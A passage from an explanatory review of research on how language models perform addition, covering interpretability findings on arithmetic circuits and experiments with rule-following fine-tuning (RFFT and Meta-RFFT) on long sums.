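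The network still carried out the correct calculation internally. The researchers applied its final output step to the values in earlier layers to see what answer each layer would have given. In the second-to-last layer, this produced the true first digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. In the last layer, it produced almost none of the true digits and nearly all of the memorised ones.

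Du and colleagues traced the change to small alterations in neurons that already took part in addition. One neuron responded strongly when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Before memorisation, it responded to 3536 + 4028, whose true answer is 7564. Afterwards, its activity for this problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the network to give the memorised answer, 6108. When the researchers restored the earlier activity in the layers that contain such neurons, the network largely stopped giving the memorised answers and continued to add correctly.

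In this network, a memorised case was an exception within a general mechanism, so a memorised case need not be an entry in a separate table. But the analysis covers only the first digit of the answer, which a network can mostly get from the rough size of the numbers. It gives less evidence about how the network handles the exact digits.

### Heuristics in pretrained models

Researchers rely more on interventions when studying pretrained language models, because the sums in their training data are mostly unknown. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic arithmetic operations, without fine-tuning the models.

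They located the relevant components by activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and on another, such as 21 + 17. Then they repeated the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second. If the swap makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, that component affects the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and consist of thousands of units called neurons, then did most of the computation. A simple classifier could extract the answer accurately only from about the middle layers onwards.

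Researchers call these components a circuit. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the outputs of everything outside the circuit with averages over many arithmetic problems. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remained, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with everything averaged. The circuit scored 0.96. The test used only problems the model solved, so the result applies to how the model gets sums right.

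For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 across 16 layers, were enough to preserve most of this performance. The researchers mapped when each neuron was active across the grid of problems and compared the maps with patterns such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in a certain range". They classified 91% of the neurons this way, counting an overlap above 60% as a match. Each neuron makes answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, and their combined effect favours one number.

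They then switched neurons off to test whether the patterns matter. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fit its pattern from 95% to an average of 66%, and reduced it less on other problems. We would expect a partial drop like this if several heuristics support each answer. In a second experiment, they chose a problem, worked out which heuristics should apply to it and removed neurons of those types. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons of other types.

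Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether Pythia's method changed during training, using copies of the model that its developers had published from different stages. The heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic at the first stage when it could do arithmetic well, and many of the final model's heuristics appeared gradually after that. At every stage, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no sign of a general algorithm taking over late in training, as happens in grokking.

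Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. The ablations support the claim that the neurons matter and that each one helps with a recognisable set of problems. They don't show whether the neurons work as independent tricks. A neuron that was part of an orderly calculation would also respond to sums in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and removing it would cause errors on just those sums.

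### A helix for every number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is such a calculation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with each number as one token. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They found that the models represent a number partly by its size, as a position along a line, and partly by its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and the circle that repeats every 10 together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height gives the number's size and direction gives its last digit. The line and all four circles make a more complicated helix, which takes nine values to describe. The line is needed to tell apart numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

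The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this shape by replacing its internal values for the first number with the nearest point on the fitted helix. The original values scored 8.34 on their measure of how far a replacement restores the right answer, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine values. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the model's information about the number.

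GPT-J appears to add in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock method from the small networks. Their evidence is weakest for the middle stage. They showed that its layers receive helices for a and b and produce one for the sum, but they could not find the multiplication of sines and cosines that the Clock requires. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

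The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that 1% to 2% of the neurons account for most of the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads from the ten-step circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as part of a larger collection of heuristics, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods running together. They disagree about whether the neurons share a common representation of the sum. The helix experiments are good evidence that they do in GPT-J. But GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it is clearly not carrying out the Clock method exactly, and conflicts among many partial signals would explain such errors well.

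### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 + 59, and found a similar division between computing the sum's approximate size and computing its last digit. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the technique. The researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, replace those layers with it, and trace how its units, called features, affect each other. Because the imitation may differ from the original model, they check their findings by intervening in the original.

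The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in this map carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate supplies the tens digit.

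The feature for 6 and 9 is close to what Hu and colleagues call a unit rule. It is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one citation, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose numbering starts from 1959, and the feature helped it reach 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to 36 + 59 could not be used in this way. The model seems to reuse the fact about 6 and 9 wherever predicting the text requires addition.

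But the method as a whole depends on the numbers being short. If the exact path supplies only the last digit, the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. That requires accuracy to a few per cent for two-digit numbers but a few parts in a billion for nine-digit numbers, so a model adding nine-digit numbers would need some other way to get the middle digits.

### Parts that many sums share

The labels "cases" and "rules" fit the results of Hu and colleagues' test, but they poorly describe the mechanisms researchers have found inside these networks. Those mechanisms consist of parts used for many sums, such as a position on a dial, a neuron for results in a certain range or a feature for 6 and 9. None of them looks up the nearest remembered sum and adjusts it. If gaps in the training data leave one of these parts missing or distorted, the errors can look like dependence on cases, as can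 errors from a missing column fact.

Asking how many sums share each part of a network's mechanism, and which numbers the mechanism can handle, is more informative than asking whether the network uses cases or rules. Each entry in a lookup table serves one sum, while a network that has grokked modular addition uses the same few circles for every pair of numbers. The pretrained models fall somewhere in between. But even the grokked network can handle only the 113 numbers it was trained on, because no other number has a position on its circles. The helix studies likewise cover only numbers that have their own token.

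None of these studies found the column-by-column loop of written addition, but their setups gave it little chance to appear. The networks answered short problems directly, and GPT-J, Pythia and Llama received each number as a single token, so they had no columns to work through. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

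## Teaching a model to recite and follow the addition procedure

Rule-following fine-tuning (RFFT) trains a model to write out every step of the column addition loop, along with the instruction behind it. Hu and colleagues compare the ordinary scratchpad to teaching children addition by example without explaining the reason for each step. They hoped that a model that states each rule before using it could also add numbers longer than those it was trained on.

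### One sum in three formats

For 59 + 13, a direct-answer example contains only the problem, 59+13=, and the result, 72. In the scratchpad format that Hu and colleagues use, the model writes five short lines:

```
59+13,,C:0
# added 9+3+0=2
5+1,2,C:1
# added 5+1+1=7
+,72,C:0
```

C is the carry, and the number before it is the result so far. The line 9+3+0=2 gives only the digit to write down, so it is false as ordinary arithmetic. The carry of 1 appears on the next line without explanation.

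An RFFT example starts with an instruction to follow the code and gives the two numbers as lists of digits, [5, 9] and [1, 3]. A short Python program for column addition appears below them. It uses "pop", which removes the last item from a list and returns it, and "insert", which here puts an item at the front of a list. In Python, % gives the remainder of a division and // gives the whole part, so 12 % 10 is 2 and 12 // 10 is 1.

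The program sets the result to an empty list and the carry to 0. It then repeats six lines for each column:

| Line of the program | Units column | Tens column |
|---|---|---|
| `while num1 or num2:` | [5, 9] and [1, 3] contain digits, so enter the loop | [5] and [1] contain digits, so go round again |
| `digit1=num1.pop() if num1 else 0` | [5, 9] becomes [5], and digit1 is 9 | [5] becomes [], and digit1 is 5 |
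| `digit2=num2.pop() if num2 else 0` | [1, 3] becomes [1], and digit2 is 3 | [1] becomes [], and digit2 is 1 |
| `total=digit1+digit2+carry` | 9 + 3 + 0 = 12 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| `result.insert(0,total%10)` | [] becomes [2] | [2] becomes [7, 2] |
| `carry=total//10` | 1 | 0 |

For most lines of the program, the model copies the line, writes the current values of the variables, performs the operation and writes the values again. To get the first digit, for example, it copies the line, writes num1=[5,9], notes that the list is not empty, writes num1.pop(), and then writes num1=[5] and digit1=9. Numbered captions in English, such as "check the stop criterion", introduce the parts of the program.

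After the tens column, the model goes back to the top of the loop and exits because both lists are empty. The carry is 0, so it skips the line that would put a leftover carry at the front and returns [7, 2].

In 2021, Nye and colleagues had already trained models to write such traces. In their "scratchpad tracing", a model receives a program and writes each line as it would run, followed by the values of all the variables. On small artificial programs, tracing raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model from 20% to 41.5%. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, tracing did worse than predicting the output directly, at 5% against 10%. RFFT splits each line into smaller operations and adds the English captions.

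### From five digits to nine and twelve

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on sums of numbers with one to five digits, separately for each format. They used only 100 training sums for GPT-3.5 and averaged its results over five runs. For Llama, the paper reports about 500,000 training sums in its description of the set-up but 150,000 in two later places.

The researchers tested Llama on 1,500 sums of each length up to nine digits, and GPT-3.5 on 500 sums of each length from six to 15 digits. The length of the written procedure limited how long the sums could be. For Llama, they allowed up to 64 tokens for an example with a direct answer, 512 for one with a scratchpad and 4,096 for one in the RFFT format.

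With RFFT, Llama got about 91% of nine-digit sums right (91.1% in the text, 90.1% in a table), compared with less than 40% with the scratchpad. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right, which Hu and colleagues describe as over 40% higher than with the scratchpad.

Hu and colleagues also tried two other models. With 20,000 training sums, Llama-2-70B reached almost the same accuracy as the 7B model. davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, was trained on the same 100 sums as GPT-3.5 but could only add numbers of up to about eight digits. They infer that stronger models need fewer examples to learn a rule, and that pre-training may teach a general ability to follow rules. The comparison between davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 supports this, but the Llama comparison is weak evidence because they report no run of the 7B model on 20,000 sums, and it might have done just as well.

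### Why the scratchpad fell behind

GPT-3.5 did worse after training on 100 scratchpad examples than after training on 100 direct answers. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 could already add fairly well, getting 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly. A direct answer starts with the highest digit, while a scratchpad starts with the lowest, so they suspect that scratchpad training disrupted the method the model already had.

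If so, more training should help, and it did. GPT-3.5 did better with 5,000 scratchpad examples than with 100 direct answers, though still worse than with 100 RFFT examples. The amount of training text probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. The scratchpad run went through 5,000 examples once and the RFFT run went through 100 examples four times, so the scratchpad run covered 12.5 times as many examples, counting repeats. Judging by the token limits for Llama, an RFFT example is perhaps eight times as long, so the scratchpad run probably still included more text.

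But the formats also differ in how they write each column's sum. RFFT writes 9+3+0=12 and then finds the 2 and the 1 separately, so every equation agrees with what the model learned in pre-training, while the scratchpad equations often contradict it. The scratchpad also never shows a total from which the model could read off the carry, which can lead to errors like one Llama made on 687,042 + 86,208. The model correctly wrote 0+2+0=2 in the hundreds column but then recorded a carry of 1, so it answered 774,250 instead of 773,250.

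RFFT also separates the digits, unlike the scratchpad examples that Hu and colleagues print. This makes no difference to Llama 2, which has a token for each digit. GPT-3.5's tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token, so in the scratchpad format the model must have learned that a token such as 042 ends in 2. In the RFFT format, the 2 is a separate item in a list.

Scratchpad tracing examples also give the numbers as lists and compute the true total, but when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 of these traces, it did significantly worse on long sums than after RFFT. Separate digits and true equations are therefore not enough to explain RFFT's results, and the smaller operations or the captions must also help. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to RFFT's lead over the ordinary scratchpad.

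### Other tasks and rules in English

Hu and colleagues tested RFFT with GPT-3.5 on two more tasks, again with 100 training examples of lengths 1 to 5 and tests of lengths 6 to 15. One was base-9 addition, which can use the same program as ordinary addition except that it divides by 9 instead of 10. A model can therefore still use familiar facts such as 7 + 6 = 13 and then convert the total. The other was joining the last letters of a list of surnames, so that King and Kaur give "gr". RFFT did significantly better than direct answers and scratchpads on both tasks.

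The rule can also be written in English instead of code. In this version, the prompt describes column addition in numbered sentences, and the model recites each sentence before applying it. For 59 + 13, it would state that the rightmost digits are 9 and 3 and that 5 and 1 remain, then that 9, 3 and the carry 0 add up to 12. Hu and colleagues present this version as evidence that the method does not depend on code.

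Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, applied the same method to other number tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared it with a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to answer directly:

| Task | Digits | Rule-following | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding decimals | 6 | 100% | 79% |
| Multiplying fractions | 3 | 88% | 20% |
| Remainder after dividing whole numbers | 7 | 43% | 5% |

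The remainder task shows that a model can still be wrong more than half the time with a written procedure. The method was also about 17 times slower than answering directly, and the model could not add seven-digit decimals within a 2,000-token limit. Yang and colleagues consider this use of time and tokens unsustainable for an operation as basic as arithmetic, which may be only a small part of a real task.

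RFFT does not always beat simpler formats. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) later compared the formats on 12 tasks taken from programming exercises and a test of number skills. On some tasks, training on scratchpads or even direct answers generalized to longer problems better than RFFT did.

### Which parts of the format matter

To find out what makes RFFT work, Hu and colleagues removed one part of the format at a time and retrained the model:

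| What they removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The recited line of code before each step | Large drop, the worst of the five |
| The English captions | Large drop |
| The reminder of the variables before each line | Some drop |
| The separate treatment of each line, so that the model writes several lines in one step | Little effect, sometimes a gain |
| The program in the prompt | Little effect, sometimes a gain |

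The model did about as well when the prompt left out the program, which is the explicit rule the method is named for. This is probably because every training example used the same program. A model can memorise a few lines of code from 100 examples, let alone 150,000, after which the copy in the prompt adds no information. Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter prompt may even help the model focus on applying the rule.

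"Following" a rule here therefore means that the fine-tuned model executes a procedure it has memorized, and it need not read that procedure from the prompt. This isn't a defect in itself, since people also add from memory. But the experiment gives no evidence that the model would follow a different rule. One could test this by changing a line of the program after training, for instance from `total%10` to `total%9`, and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test. For part of their later work on training with many tasks, Hu, Kang and colleagues gave each of 100,000 artificial examples its own program, to encourage the model to rely on the rule in the prompt.

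It is less clear why the recited lines matter so much. Hu and colleagues think that a line such as `total=digit1+digit2+carry` specifies which three values the model needs. In the scratchpad, the model has to learn that the third number in 9+3+0 is the carry. A recited line also marks the model's place in the procedure, and an arbitrary label for each step might mark it equally well. Replacing the lines of code with meaningless labels would distinguish between these two explanations. The extra computation that longer text allows is probably not the reason, because accuracy hardly changed when the model worked through several lines in one step.

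Two papers give better evidence on why it helps to write the variables next to the step that uses them. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a list of arithmetic steps, each combining two earlier results. Average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. *The Imitation Game* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a format related to RFFT that copies the values for each step next to that step. The format is modelled on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The fine-tuned model handled longer problems well, and when it wrote a result, its attention was mostly on those nearby copies.

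### Rules in the prompt without fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model can use the rules without any change to its weights. They gave GPT-3.5 five worked examples in one of the three formats, with numbers of up to five digits, then asked it to add numbers of up to ten digits.

On ordinary addition, examples with rules gave lower accuracy than examples with direct answers. On base-9 addition, the examples with rules still worked well, while accuracy with the other two formats was far lower than on ordinary addition. Hu and colleagues conclude that explicit rules help with unfamiliar tasks but can interfere when the model already has shortcuts, as happened with other models in later experiments. They think a model needs fine-tuning to use rules on a familiar task.

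In one respect, the base-9 result is better evidence of following a given rule than the fine-tuning results are. GPT-3.5 could rarely solve base-9 sums without examples, so it must have got much of what it needed from the prompt. Five sums of up to five digits cover at most 25 of the 162 column facts of base-9 addition, so the model is unlikely to have just copied matching steps. It more likely took the procedure from the prompt and did the arithmetic itself. But each example contained both the program and a full trace of its execution, so it is unclear whether the model used the rule as stated or inferred it from the traces.

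A model given a complete procedure in its prompt doesn't always carry it out. The models that Panda and colleagues tested averaged 63% correct when the procedure had five steps and 20% when it had 95. They often gave no answer, answered too early or wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained, and they hardly ever corrected a wrong answer. The test is harder than column addition in some ways, because it includes division and decimals and requires answers correct to three decimal places. The average also includes two models that did badly at every length. But the accuracy of several others fell by more than 55 percentage points between the shortest procedures and the longest, including that of Kimi K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters.

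### How the errors grow with length

If a model has learned the right procedure and only makes random slips, the chance p of a slip per digit should be the same at every length. Turning the compounding formula round gives p from the accuracy on n-digit sums:

p = 1 − (accuracy)^(1/n)

The table applies this to the accuracies that Hu and colleagues report for the two Llama models after RFFT.

| Digits | Llama-2-7B | Implied slips per digit | Llama-2-70B | Implied slips per digit |
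|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.07% | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 0.09% | 97.8% | 0.32% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 0.48% | 97.0% | 0.38% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 1.2% | 89.8% | 1.2% |

The rate is far from constant, rising about 17-fold between six and nine digits for the 7B model. At the six-digit rate, the model would have got 99.4% of nine-digit sums right. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the accuracies correspond to about six errors in 1,500 six-digit sums and about 150 in 1,500 nine-digit sums. The paper's text gives the nine-digit accuracy as 91.1%, which would lower the nine-digit rate only to 1.0%.

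Longer numbers require more work per column, but not enough to explain the drop in accuracy. The model keeps rewriting the lists of remaining digits, so the number of digits it copies grows roughly with the square of the length, and a nine-digit sum involves 2.25 times as much copying as a six-digit one. If the chance of error for each copied digit were constant, accuracy at nine digits would still be 99.1%. Some part of the procedure therefore becomes less reliable as the numbers get longer.

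Hu and colleagues examined the errors and found that the models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes failed to carry out a basic operation, usually "pop". For example, "pop" should remove only the final 7 from the list [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7], but in rare cases a model removed the 3 as well.

In another case, Llama was adding 7,853 and 868,810. In the tens column it correctly shortened [8, 6, 8, 8, 1] to [8, 6, 8, 8], but it recorded the removed digit as 8 instead of 1. It then computed 5 + 8 = 13, carried the 1 and finished the remaining columns without a mistake. Its answer was 876,733 instead of 876,663, an error consistent with following the right procedure but misreading one digit.

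Other research suggests that language models are generally weak at picking out a digit. Yang and colleagues asked models to return the digit at a given position in a long whole number. On the longest numbers, GPT-4o was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The comparison with the RFFT models isn't exact, because GPT-4o reads three digits per token and had to count positions, while the RFFT models were given separate digits and needed only the last one.

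Hu and colleagues suggest that the pop errors may increase with length because models hallucinate more as their output gets longer, or because they handle long contexts poorly. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. That cannot explain the falling scores in column addition, because a model that has made one mistake has usually already got the sum wrong. Longer text also lowered accuracy in the running-total experiment, since even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

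The length of the lists can also matter, however much text comes before them. Llama trained on lists of at most five input digits, so popping a digit from a list of nine was new to it. The small transformer that Lee and colleagues trained on three-digit sums failed in the same way when it copied 8,465 as 846. Kraus and colleagues' analysis suggests that copying text with repeated items breaks down at new lengths. The lists in both errors above fit this, with their repeated 7s, 8s and 9s, but two examples are weak evidence. To separate the effects of list length and text length, one could put a five-digit sum after a long irrelevant text. If the model still popped digits correctly, the length of the lists would be the more likely cause of the errors.

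Hu, Kang and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 models were trained with RFFT on a single task, a large share of their errors on longer problems came from running the loop the wrong number of times, either stopping too early or continuing until they ran out of room. This qualifies the earlier finding that models always choose the right line, because deciding whether to repeat the loop is a step of the program. Their tasks were more varied than addition and went up to length 30, so the loop check may be easier for nine-digit sums.

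### Is this reasoning by rules?

Hu and colleagues conclude that RFFT steers transformers towards rule-based reasoning. All their evidence for this comes from testing models on problems longer than those in training. They never applied the withheld-square test to RFFT, although they had based their finding that transformers reason by cases on that test.

In one sense, the length test is more demanding than the withheld square. No sum of two 12-digit numbers is near a sum of five-digit numbers on the grid, so GPT-3.5 cannot have found its answers by adjusting a neighbouring sum from the fine-tuning data. But longer numbers contain the same pairs of digits as shorter ones, whereas the withheld square removed four column steps from training, such as 4 + 4 + 1, and GPT-2 with a scratchpad failed on the sums that needed them. The length test doesn't show whether reciting the rule would have helped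 with those steps.

There is reason to doubt that it would. The line `total=digit1+digit2+carry` requires the model to add three numbers but doesn't show how. The model has to know already that 9 + 3 + 0 is 12, since the recited procedure only specifies when to use that fact.

GPT-3.5 must have learned many of these facts before fine-tuning. Even 100 random sums of two five-digit numbers would contain only 500 columns and miss about a tenth of the 200 column facts. The real training set included shorter numbers, so it probably missed more. A model that knew only the facts in those 100 random sums would have every fact it needed for about a third of 12-digit sums, but GPT-3.5 got more than 95% right.

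RFFT therefore gave GPT-3.5 an orderly way to use arithmetic it had already learned. That is an achievement, and it fits the definition of reasoning by rules, which allows for memorised unit rules. But it makes the comparison with the scratchpad experiments on GPT-2 unfair, because GPT-2 had probably learned much less arithmetic in pre-training to make up for the steps that Hu and colleagues deliberately removed. A pretrained Llama or GPT-3.5 might also pass the withheld-square test with a scratchpad, because it has already learned that 4 + 4 + 1 is 9.

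The definition also requires the set of unit rules to be finite and small enough for training to cover. The digit sums, remainders and carries meet this condition because a column's total is never more than 19. "Pop" doesn't meet it if the model learns the result for each list separately, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible lists by ten. To count as a rule, "pop" has to be a general skill of copying all but the last item of a list of any length. The errors suggest that Llama had learned this skill only partly. RFFT largely solved the problem of carrying digits across long numbers, but it requires the model to copy long lists, and copying also gets harder as the lists get longer.

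Repeating the withheld-square experiment on GPT-2 with the RFFT format would test the claim directly, because results for direct answers and scratchpads already exist for comparison. With the scratchpad, GPT-2 solved 42 + 43 but failed on 47 + 48, which requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 that it had not seen in fine-tuning. If it failed the same way with RFFT, reciting the rule would not have helped with the missing step. If it solved both sums, reciting the rule would have let it carry out that step without having seen it.

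## Training rule-following across many tasks

Ordinary RFFT needs a new program, new worked traces and another round of training for every task. In *Beyond Single-Task*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to make rule-following transfer between tasks, so that a model trained on many procedures would need little help with a new one. They had in mind human experts, who see the principle behind an unfamiliar problem, while novices see only its surface features. Their method, Meta-RFFT, trains a model on dozens of other tasks before introducing the target task.

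### Two stages of training

The published paper has 86 tasks. The first version had 88. Hu, Kang and colleagues used 76 of those for the many-task stage, which they call RF-pretraining, and kept 12 for testing. Most of the tasks come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. One LeetCode task is to add up the digits of a number repeatedly until a single digit remains. Tasks from other sources include puzzles, such as keeping track of a coin as some people flip it and others don't.

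Every task repeats a short step, and a task's length is roughly the number of items to work through, such as the number of people in the coin puzzle. The researchers left out tasks with hard individual steps, such as sorting a whole list or multiplying large numbers, because they wanted to know whether a model could keep following a procedure, not whether it could do each step.

The traces look like those of ordinary RFFT. For RF-pretraining, the researchers made 300 traces per task for each length from 1 to 15, about 310,000 in all. In the second stage, called adaptation, the model trained on 5,000 traces of one test task, with lengths from 1 to 5. It was then tested on 100 problems of each length from 6 to 30. None of the 12 test tasks, which include whole-number addition, appeared in RF-pretraining.

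Hu, Kang and colleagues used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the same target problems without the many-task stage, using direct answers, scratchpads or single-task RFFT.

### Longer problems, and the tasks where simpler formats did better

With the 7B model, accuracy fell slowly with length after Meta-RFFT and much faster after the other three kinds of training. With the 32B model, accuracy fell very little after Meta-RFFT, even at length 30, which is six times as long as the longest problem in the adaptation data, but it still declined on many tasks after the other kinds of training. Hu, Kang and colleagues infer that stronger base models benefit more. That is plausible, but the two runs also differed in method, because RF-pretraining adjusted all the weights of the 7B model and only a small set of the 32B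 model's.

On some tasks, scratchpads or even direct answers did better than single-task RFFT. This complicates the original argument for RFFT, because it shows that models can handle longer problems without reciting a rule and that reciting one does not always help. The length of the traces may be part of the reason. To move the zeros in a list to the end, a model giving a direct answer writes the list once, while a model following the program rewrites the remaining list at every step and may drop an item each time. The best format seems to depend on the task, and only Meta-RFFT was consistently ahead.

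The published paper also compares the adapted 32B model with two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. On sums of two 30-digit numbers, the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Training on this task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model with Meta-RFFT | 32 billion | Traces of sums with 1 to 5 digits | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | None beyond its general training | 72% |
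| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | None beyond its general training | 32% |

The gap is too large to be chance. Even if each model faced only 100 sums, as in the first version's tests, the margin of error on the 95% would be about four points either way. But the comparison favoured the 32B model, which had just been trained to add with a prescribed procedure in a format designed for long problems. The reasoning models were general-purpose systems that had to choose their own method and had not been tuned to carry it out digit by digit. Their scores show how they handled long sums without guidance, and they might do much better if given the program and a worked trace. Both reasoning models also date from early 2025, so the result does not describe the current leading models.

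Comparing Meta-RFFT with single-task RFFT on the same 32B model is a better way to judge its value, because the two then differ only in the many-task stage. If errors were independent and equally likely in every column, the 32B model's 95% accuracy on 30 digits after Meta-RFFT would mean errors in about 0.17% of columns, compared with about 1.2% for Llama-2-7B on nine digits after single-task RFFT. The base models are different, so the whole improvement can't be due to the training, but whatever went wrong for Llama between six and nine digits was not a general limit on following written procedures.

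### Loops that stop too early or never stop

Many of the failures on long problems were loop errors, in which the model left the loop too early or never left it. In a sum, leaving the loop early would cut off the highest digits of the answer. Panda and colleagues' tests of untuned models suggest that this weakness is common.

On the LeetCode tasks, models' loop counts were significantly closer to the correct counts after Meta-RFFT than after single-task RFFT, measuring the gap as a share of the correct count. The researchers suggest that keeping the right count is a sub-skill that models learn in RF-pretraining, since nearly every trace there gives them practice at it.

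The researchers also ruled out better fit to the target task as the explanation for Meta-RFFT's advantage on long problems. By the end of adaptation, models with and without the many-task stage fitted the training traces about equally well on most tasks. Copies of the Meta-RFFT models saved after 60 of the 156 adaptation steps fitted the traces worse than the finished single-task models did, but still handled long problems better.

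It is less clear why a model should miscount at all. The addition program loops as long as either list contains digits, and the model has just written out both lists, so it only has to check whether they are empty. A model that has never run the loop more than five times might rely less on the lists than on how long the loop has been running, and stop where a trace usually stops. Or it might apply the check correctly to lists it has already corrupted. In the original RFFT experiments, models occasionally removed two digits where "pop" should remove one. If that happens to both lists, the loop ends a column early, and this counts as a loop error even though the model applied the loop condition correctly. Sorting failures into loop errors and all others can't separate these cases, but checking whether the written lists were actually empty at each premature exit could.

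### New rules without retraining

A model that can follow rules in general should also be able to follow a new rule without adaptation. To test this, Hu, Kang and colleagues trained another version of their models to work from a single example, using prompts that each contained one solved problem followed by a new problem.

They also added 100,000 artificial problems, each with its own rule. Each rule takes two lists with meaningless names and applies a random series of small operations to them, such as removing the last item, reversing the list or adding a number to the first item. In one example, the lists are [3] and [50, 31]. The rule removes the 3 from the first list and the 50 from the second, then removes the 31 because it is odd. It adds 53 to the first list because the second is now empty, and stops with the answer [53].

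Nobody could guess that answer from similar problems. The researchers wrote 22 operations by hand, and the example uses eight of them in a row, so there are more than ten billion possible programs of that length. A model can't memorise them all and has to read the one in the prompt. This design fixes a weakness of the original RFFT experiments, in which the model could memorise the one program it needed.

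With one worked example in the prompt, the models with this training did far better on the LeetCode test tasks than the same Qwen models without it. This is good evidence that the skill doesn't depend on fine-tuning for each task. But the Qwen models without this training had not been trained on the trace format either, so part of the difference may come from practice in laying out the steps. Accuracy on new artificial programs, especially ones with operations outside the original 22, would be a cleaner test of reading rules.

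The researchers also tested whether the models had only become used to particular Python commands. They took the task of adding up digits until one remains and rewrote its program as numbered English instructions. For 32, the model finds the last digit, 2, adds it to the sum and removes it from the number, does the same with the 3, and ends with 5. Although RF-pretraining had used only code, the Meta-RFFT model clearly outperformed the single-task model at lengths from 12 to 30. So the benefit doesn't depend on the wording of the commands, though this was only one task out of 12, and the English version keeps the program's structure, including an instruction to return to the start of the loop.

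Neither stage showed any sign of grokking. Accuracy on longer problems improved early in training and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about whether grokking can occur, because Nanda and colleagues' network needed about 10,000 passes through its data, while Hu, Kang and colleagues' models made at most one pass in each stage.

### What carries over

Hu, Kang and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow rules transfers between tasks. Their results also fit a narrower explanation, that the models became used to long loops.

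Comparing the Meta-RFFT model with a single-task model changes two things at once, the variety of rules and the length of the traces in training. Training on one task with lengths 1 to 5 rarely includes traces with more than a few passes through the loop. RF-pretraining used lengths up to 15, so the Meta-RFFT model was trained on many longer traces. Test lengths from 6 to 15 were therefore new to it only for the particular task being tested. A problem of length 30 is six times as long as the longest in the adaptation data but only twice as long as the longest in RF-pretraining.

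The stopping rule for RF-pretraining adds to the doubt. The researchers ended training when the model stopped improving at predicting traces of length 31. These traces came from the training tasks, not the test tasks, and the model did not learn from them directly. Even so, the rule selects the version of the model that performs best at lengths just beyond the longest test.

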